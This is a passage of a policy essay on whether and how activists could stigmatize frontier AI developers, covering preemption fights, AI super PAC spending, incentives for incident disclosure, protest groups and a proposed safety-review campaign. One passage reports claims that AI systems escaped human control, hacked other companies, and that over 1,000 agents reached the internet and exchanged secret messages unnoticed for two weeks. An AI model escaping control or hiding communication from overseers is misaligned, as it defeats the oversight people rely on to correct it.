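The industry's allies have tried to replace state laws with weaker national rules or no rules at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt since then to override state AI laws and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

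In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that offered more in exchange for freezing state laws on AI development for three years. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

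The critics had good reasons unrelated to stigma, since the freeze would have stopped states from responding to new dangers. But someone who mainly fears a catastrophe might have wanted to negotiate, because the twice-yearly audits are more frequent than any state requires. The more stigmatized the industry becomes, the harder it will be for a politician to defend a bargain that gives it anything.

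### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. These super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic supports a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

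Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in June's Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected the industry's critics. But other legislators may have learned that writing an AI law can lead opponents to spend millions of dollars against them.

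After the primaries, the super PACs became cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the industry had realized how much the public disliked it. AI donors may also have preferred safe seats because backing sure winners pleases future members of Congress and improves a super PAC's record. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC benefited in this way by spreading money across safe races. It won all 74 of them and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

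Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those whom Public First supported, so a national swing to the Democrats explains the pattern better than stigma against AI money does.

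Super PACs also make it harder to shame a candidate for taking the money, because a politician can't return an advert somebody else paid for the way they could return a donation, and can truthfully say they never asked for it. Voters who learned to despise all AI money would also punish Public First's candidates, even though that network wants stricter rules. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If donors agree with him, they may spend less in 2028, or they may move the money to lobbyists, whom voters seldom see.

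### Will companies admit what went wrong?

The effect of stigma on disclosure matters more for AI than it did for tobacco. Scientists could count lung cancer deaths without the tobacco companies' help, but nobody outside an AI company can easily count the times an unreleased model tried to escape its controls. Regulators need the company to report such incidents, and auditors need it to hand over the right files.

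AI companies have recently seen their own admissions used to support a ban on artificial superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked other companies. It also says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. It holds the companies to their earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Sanders had every right to use this material, and voters should know about it. But a company lawyer who read the announcement might advise against volunteering as much next time, or making any promises.

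Suppose that a company loses *s* in business and reputation if it admits an incident. If it hides the incident, somebody finds out with probability *p*, and the company then loses *s* plus a further amount *c* for the cover-up. A company that cares only about these losses will admit the incident if *s* < *p*(*s* + *c*), that is, if *c* > *s*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If the chance of discovery is 20%, *c* has to be more than four times *s*. If the chance is 50%, *c* only has to be more than *s*.

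Stigma for having incidents raises *s* and makes hiding them more attractive, while stigma for lying about them raises *c* and makes hiding them less attractive. Campaigners who want disclosure should therefore condemn concealment most harshly, although they can't make the public do the same. Auditors and whistleblowers help by raising *p*. A $1 million fine adds very little to *c* for a company this large. If people already believe the worst about a company, admitting another incident may do it little further harm, but the same may be true of lying about one.

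Stigma against an industry can also make its companies watch each other. After Three Mile Island, American utilities knew that another accident anywhere would discredit them all, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share reports of mishaps (Joseph Rees, *Hostages of Each Other*, 1994). Their shared fear of disgrace led them to be open with each other but not with outsiders, and the institute doesn't publish its ratings of individual plants.

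The state laws make a similar compromise. California's *SB 53* and the Illinois law both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Illinois will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2029. This secrecy lowers *s* and should produce more honest reports, but it also denies campaigners the kind of material that disgraced the tobacco companies. Illinois does make developers publish their audit reports, with redactions.

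Whistleblowers can reveal what a company won't, as Wigand did at Brown & Williamson, but the law doesn't protect all of them. Illinois defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, which could leave out an engineer who discovers a problem by chance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies often use contractors for safety tests, and that creating new AI risks is often legal. Stigma could give potential whistleblowers another reason to speak, or it could make them leave before they see anything to report.

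### Would development move abroad?

Many opponents of a slowdown accept that frontier AI is dangerous but say shaming American companies would only help foreign ones. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

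Fur farming did grow in China after fur lost prestige in the West. AI companies couldn't move as easily as mink farmers, but the objection doesn't depend on their moving, because foreign rivals could catch up. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. If American developers paused for longer than that while Chinese developers kept up their pace, China would take the lead.

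An American pause might also slow Chinese developers, because part of their progress comes from studying American models and papers. The Sanders-Casar bill would also use export controls, which could limit their supply of advanced chips. These measures might delay superintelligence, but a country that wanted it badly enough could still build it eventually, so advocates of a ban need an agreement with China.

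Sanders argues that such an agreement is possible because Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. In this view, domestic support has to come first, because the Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority. The Senate approved Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, after years of mass protest against nuclear weapons. The protests may not have been decisive, because Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending and Reagan had long been uneasy about nuclear war.

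Popular support doesn't guarantee a treaty either. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning nuclear tests, although polls found that most Americans supported it. Few of them cared enough to vote against a senator who had opposed it. Most Americans also want AI to slow down, and stigma might strengthen that mild preference enough to make senators afraid to oppose it. It would have no such effect on Chinese leaders, who would still need a reason to believe that the United States would keep its promises.

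A law that already restrained American developers would be one such reason, and Congress could pass it without a treaty. But Trump could veto it, so unless he changed his mind, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to enact it before January 2029.

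## Should AI advocates use stigma, and under what rules?

President Trump could veto a ban until January 2029, so advocates who want frontier developers to stop sooner may rely more on public condemnation. They would be disgracing people on purpose, which many would consider wrong even if it worked. Public health experts have argued about this since the 2000s, when campaigns against smoking seemed to succeed partly by shaming smokers.

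### The dispute over smokers

Public health officials learned to fight stigma during the AIDS epidemic, because people who feared disgrace put off HIV tests and treatment, which made them sicker and helped the virus spread. In *Stigma and the ethics of public health* (2008), the ethicist Ronald Bayer asked whether stigma always has such effects. He thought stigmatizing smoking might be unfair to smokers in the short term but still do them a lot of good, because it could lead them to quit.

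Bayer and Jennifer Stuber had already argued that the severity of the stigma matters. In a passage Voigt quotes, they distinguish policies that cause discomfort from policies that mortify, and limits on where people may smoke from limits on their right to work, get insurance or live where they choose. The stigma Miller forecasts would fail this test, because landlords and daycare centres would turn away researchers' families.

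The law professor Scott Burris (2008), in *Stigma, ethics and policy*, denied that stigma is a matter of degree. He had no objection to making smoking look uncool or frightening. But he thought stigma was cruel at any strength, because it treats a person as less than human, and hard to contain. He called it a "losing public health practice" even against very harmful behaviour. Riley, Ulrich and colleagues (2017), in *Decreasing Smoking but Increasing Stigma?*, report that lung cancer patients who never smoked feel stigmatized too, which supports his view that stigma is hard to contain.

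Voigt doubts that campaigners can make smoking look bad without stigmatizing smokers. A campaign that calls smoking abnormal tells smokers that they are in a minority and that they are doing something wrong, which comes close to a definition of stigma. Voigt also sees no way to do the calculation that Bayer's argument seems to need, because nobody knows how much shame preventing one cancer would justify.

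The use of stigma in public health is still disputed. *Stigmatization of Not-Knowing as a Public Health Tool* (2021) does not rule it out but urges great caution. In Health Policy Watch's *Stigma Has No Place in Public Health, Anthropologist Warns* (2026), Alex Brewis argues that shame often defeats the purpose of the health measures that use it.

Ploug, Holm and Gjerris (2015), in *The stigmatization dilemma in public health policy*, reject deliberate stigma in almost every case but accept some stigma as a side effect of a useful measure. Their example is Danish pig farming. Reported human infections with a drug-resistant bacterium linked to pig farms rose from 12 in 2007 to more than 1,000 in 2014. Two journalists asked which farms had tested positive, and the authorities refused to say, partly because they feared that the public would stigmatize the farmers. Denmark's ombudsman later sided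 with the journalists. Secrecy can also stigmatize people, because a public that doesn't know which farms are infected may avoid everyone who works with pigs. When every option will stigmatize somebody, Ploug and colleagues recommend the one that stigmatizes the fewest people, as mildly and briefly as possible, and never permanently.

If a frontier developer hides a dangerous incident, publishing the facts will damage its reputation, just as reporting an infection on a farm damages the farm's. But the public needs those facts to judge the danger. Calling the company's staff traitors gives the public no new information, so its main purpose is to disgrace the staff.

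*Stigmatization and Denormalization as Public Health Policies* argues that stigma makes the people who condemn others complacent. The essay draws on Immanuel Kant, who thought that people should judge themselves against the moral law and not against one another. Stigma encourages flattering comparisons, such as "At least I'm not a crack addict!" Someone who despises OpenAI's engineers may feel that this is enough and keep paying for ChatGPT. The essay also warns that campaigners will be tempted to manipulate people through fear and disgust instead of giving them reasons, and Miller expected stigma to work largely through disgust.

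### Does it matter that the target is rich?

Several of these objections are weaker when the target is a frontier developer. A company has no feelings to hurt. Ploug and colleagues object partly to governments that harm people for their own good, whereas AI campaigners are private citizens who say they are protecting everyone else. An engineer can also escape the stigma more easily than a smoker, because resigning doesn't require overcoming an addiction and other employers pay well. Resigning is harder for some engineers, such as foreigners who may have to leave the country because their visas depend on the job.

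Link and Phelan also noted that stigmatizing people requires power. AI campaigners now have much less of it than the companies, so their insults do little harm and have little effect. For the stigma to work as Miller hopes, landlords, banks and other employers would have to join in. They do have power over an individual engineer, so a campaign becomes crueller as it becomes more effective.

OpenAI's wealth lets it hire lawyers and publicists and outbid other employers for staff, but it would not protect a junior employee whose friends stop calling. Campaigners who justify harsh treatment by pointing to the industry's power should direct that treatment at the companies and the executives who decide what to build, because they hold the power.

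### Friends, enemies and voters

Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, tells people they are deluded if they think they can influence AI companies from within. She decided she had been making the same mistake with effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and financed much of the early research on AI safety. In an angry farewell on their online forum, she gave up trying to influence them and told them to be ashamed of their complicity. She said she would not be friends with anyone who worked at an AI company, or go to parties where she had to be nice to them, but would still help staff who wanted to leave or reveal something.

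Elmore thinks the money and prestige a company offers end up changing the people who try to change it from inside. One reader, who took no side on whether people should work at such a company, added that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. Elmore also pointed out that many effective altruists had once considered OpenAI a friend and now thought the same of Anthropic.

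Her farewell also insulted people who mostly agreed with her. One had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier writing, and a small movement can't easily replace a donor like that. Another of the people she insulted cited a survey of the forum's users in which 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26% wanted a pause now, 21% wanted one after some trigger, and only 5% wanted to speed up. She was criticizing people who fear the companies and befriend them anyway, so the survey doesn't refute her.

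Elmore's personal rule is easier to defend than a campaign of ostracism, in which everyone is expected to shun the engineer. People may choose their friends, and an engineer who loses one friend can find others.

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an online essay, argues that hostility could itself lead to catastrophe. It distinguishes conflict, in which two sides may still look for a deal, from enmity, in which each assumes the other wants to destroy it. People who believe they have enemies stop looking for deals and are more likely to use whatever weapons they have, including AI. Its example is a public message from Yudkowsky to Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, claiming that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. The essay asks people to consider the effects of such statements even when they believe them. Enmity matters for a pause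 because rival companies and governments would have to trust one another enough to stop together.

One person who replied to the essay argued that hostility is often one-sided already. In this view, AI companies that treat the public's safety as an obstacle face no consequences if the public stays polite, but have a reason to negotiate if it fights back. Another reply objected that avoiding talk of enmity can mislead people. Its writer suspected that Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were enemies as well as competitors, and thought that officials whose plans depend on the two cooperating should hear about it.

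Fighting back gives the public leverage only if it can hurt the companies. Otherwise, another participant warned, the stronger side may win and will then be less willing to listen. PauseAI relies on volunteers, while the AI industry's super PACs can spend millions of dollars on a single election. Advocates who want an open conflict therefore need many more people on their side before they start one.

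*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer after the April attack, proposes how to find "normies", meaning people outside the small world of AI safety. The article argues that a mass movement would let them express their anger through votes and meetings. It notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalized people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will regulate AI one way or another, and that whichever groups are organized will shape the law. McCoy expects crowds to turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, but not over extinction.

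Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI, worries that such a movement would forget about extinction. A demand that draws large crowds, such as a halt to data centers, may make poor policy, and a badly run movement could waste the credibility that AI safety experts now have. Supporters can answer that extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so there is little public attention to lose. They have a weaker answer on how to keep the stigma aimed at frontier AI. Someone who joins because of a deepfake or a lost job has no reason to spare narrow AI, and a movement that asked them to might lose them.

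### What the protest groups do

PauseAI's *Values* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. The group avoids party politics, lets its volunteers use AI and warns against "purity spirals", in which members compete to reject AI most completely.

The eight rules in PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* include obeying the law, avoiding verbal and physical aggression, and concentrating on solutions ("action over doom"). In its *Code of Conduct* for events and online forums, PauseAI asks people to "critique ideas, not people" and assume good faith. Elmore's farewell was much harsher, but she leads a separate organization, PauseAI US, and wasn't writing in PauseAI's forums. Outsiders may not realize the two organizations are separate.

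PauseAI also trains organizers and meets politicians. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports on a conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, with speakers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, who helped write the EU's AI law. ControlAI, another campaign group, holds no demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes ControlAI's main achievement as persuading members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

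Stop AI asks for far more. Its written proposal calls for governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently, destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, and disband the companies that build only such models. It would also phase out any neural network trained with more than a trillion computing operations. A laptop can do that many in seconds, so the limit would cover almost every neural network in use, including those that read X-rays.

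The proposal commits the group to nonviolence but includes plans to block the entrances of AI companies. Its goal is to bring 3.5% of the population, about 12 million Americans, into peaceful protest. It cites a study of movements that tried to overthrow governments, which is a different task from persuading a democracy to ban a technology.

In February 2025, police arrested three Stop AI protesters who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, written the previous autumn, said protesters would argue in court that they had acted to prevent imminent harms, and that a win might leave them free to keep blocking doors. Also in February 2025, a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. Stop AI (2025) announced a July protest at OpenAI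 with the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", which seems to conflict with PauseAI's rule about doom.

A hunger strike shows conviction without trapping or threatening anyone, but a company may not be able to meet the striker's demand in time even if it wants to. Three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices in September 2025, including Guido Reichstadter, who sat outside Anthropic's headquarters. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that he had left Stop AI the month before. Goldman reports that he went to jail in early December for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

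Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic in March 2026. The protesters asked AI companies' chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else did. This demand is much easier to accept than Stop AI's, but a chief executive could accept it and change nothing, because the condition might never be met.

### Condemning people over a forecast

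Unlike the deaths from smoking, a catastrophe caused by AI is still a forecast. In the discussion of enmity, one participant compared AI's critics to people who sincerely believe that vaccines or genetically modified food will kill their families. If everyone with such a belief hated the scientists they blamed, many innocent scientists would suffer. Another participant called the comparison dishonest, because accomplished scientists warn that AI could kill everyone and don't warn of that from vaccines. Their warning is a good reason to take the forecast seriously, but it doesn't make the forecast as certain as the link between smoking and cancer.

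People condemn others for creating a risk, as they do with drunk drivers, most of whom get home without hitting anyone. But researchers can compare the crash rates of drunk and sober drivers, whereas nobody can calculate a rate for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Waiting for proof may not be possible either, because proof might come only with the catastrophe itself. Stop AI argues that acting too late is worse than acting too early. People lose little if they act now and dangerous AI turns out to be many years away, but if they wait and it arrives next year, they can't turn it off.

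This is a strong argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but a weaker one for using stigma, because stigma could also make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm *L*, and a campaign has a chance *q* of lowering its probability by *d* and a chance 1 − *q* of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then (2*q* − 1)*dL*, minus any harm the campaign does to its targets.

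If *q* is 60% and *d* is one percentage point, the campaign lowers the probability by 0.2 points on average. If *L* is human extinction, that reduction could outweigh a lot of suffering among engineers. But if *q* is 50%, the expected benefit is zero however large *L* is, and if *q* is lower, a larger *L* makes the campaign worse. So the argument that the harm can't be undone supports stigma only for someone who already thinks stigma is more likely to help than to hurt.

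Nobody has measured *q*. It would be higher if stigma mostly deprived companies of staff and money, and lower if it mostly drove out worried employees or led companies to hide incidents. It also depends on what the campaign condemns. If the campaign condemns a company for training a model without a safety review, a worried employee can use that to argue for a review from inside, but the same employee has a reason to leave if it condemns everyone who works there. Campaigners who condemn the lack of review also need to show only that the company is taking a serious risk without letting anyone check, not that a catastrophe is coming.

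### A campaign for outside safety review

Suppose a group decides to stigmatize training larger models without an outside safety review. It would have to choose what to condemn, what to demand, how to forgive, who should speak, which tactics to forbid and when to stop.

Campaigns against drunk driving condemned the act and left ordinary drinkers' reputations intact. They worked better than the fur advert, which condemned people and made even owners who felt guilty defensive. One possible reason comes from the discussion of enmity, where a participant worried that a researcher who is called evil may start to behave that way, and that others who might have changed the researcher's mind will stop trying. The group should therefore criticize specific acts, for example by saying that a company began training without a review. It can name the executive who approved the decision, but it should not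 publish lists of engineers.

The act also needs a clear boundary, like the legal alcohol limit. The group could use the Illinois law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which leaves out the start-up with an X-ray program. Because the public can't see how much computing power a company uses, the group would also need a simple public list of models that have passed a review. This message will rouse fewer people than the word "traitor" would.

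The group should demand something a company can do and stay in business. Brewers could support the campaign against drunk driving, and fashion houses could give up fur and keep selling coats. A frontier developer can accept a review and still build models, but it can't accept Stop AI's demand without closing its main business. The group should ask for reviewers whom the company neither chooses nor pays, because a company could otherwise pay a friendly consultant for a favourable report. The group should also ask the company to wait until the reviewers approve.

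Campaigners who want a permanent ban may worry that such a review would make frontier development respectable, as designated drivers helped to keep bars respectable. They can still support the demand, but they should say that they want more. If they hide it, a company that agrees to the review will then face a new demand, and its rivals will conclude that concessions are pointless.

The group should also give companies and their staff a way to shed the stigma. It could set aside part of its advertising budget at the start, so that it can announce a company's compliance as prominently as it announced the accusation. It should tie each accusation to a particular model, so that the accusation lapses once that model has passed a review. This follows Ploug and colleagues' advice to stigmatize as briefly as possible. For staff, the process should be simpler than Miller's. The group should welcome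 anyone who leaves, or who argues for reviews from inside, without requiring them to denounce their colleagues.

Fashion designers ignored protesters but seem to have listened to *Vogue*, so the group should choose speakers to suit each audience. AI researchers would probably take criticism most seriously from senior scientists and former colleagues, while legislators care more about voters. John Sherman, who runs an organization that warns the public about extinction from AI, wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to speak in their own communities.

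In the same Transformer article, Leicht puts more trust in experts. Experts and ordinary people can both make this demand, since a professor can explain what a review would test and a parent can ask a senator why nobody did one.

The group should forbid threats, visits to people's homes and publishing their addresses. It should also rule out blockades, which tend to reduce public support for activists, and form letters to employees, because the "truth" campaign lost control of its letters as soon as strangers filled them in. Bayer and Stuber's distinction suggests that the group should also avoid putting pressure on anyone's housing, insurance or childcare.

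Rules like these need enforcement. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down. The organization's quick action showed that it would apply its standards to its own spokesman. A group can also decide in advance how to handle people it has no power to discipline. When PauseAI banned the suspect in the April attack from its server, a moderator began deleting his messages as usual, then stopped because investigators might need them.

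Finally, the group should write down what would make it stop. PauseAI says it is open to being wrong about how to prevent AI risks, but its statement of values lists no evidence that would persuade it. People who have given a year to a campaign can usually find a reason to continue, so the group should set these conditions before it starts and ask an outsider to check them.

The group would end the campaign if every frontier developer accepted reviews. It would suspend the campaign if the public came to despise makers of X-ray software as much as frontier developers, or if threats against AI staff doubled while threats in other unpopular industries stayed level. It would try another method if no company had moved toward accepting reviews after two years. Six months would be too short, because the "truth" anti-smoking campaign had no clear effect on smoking until its second year. If independent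 reviewers with full access kept finding less danger than the group had claimed, it would say so publicly.

A stigma can last longer than the campaign that started it, so the group has more control before the stigma spreads than afterwards. Before paying for television adverts, the group could try the campaign on computer science students at a few universities, and survey their views of frontier developers and other AI companies before and after.
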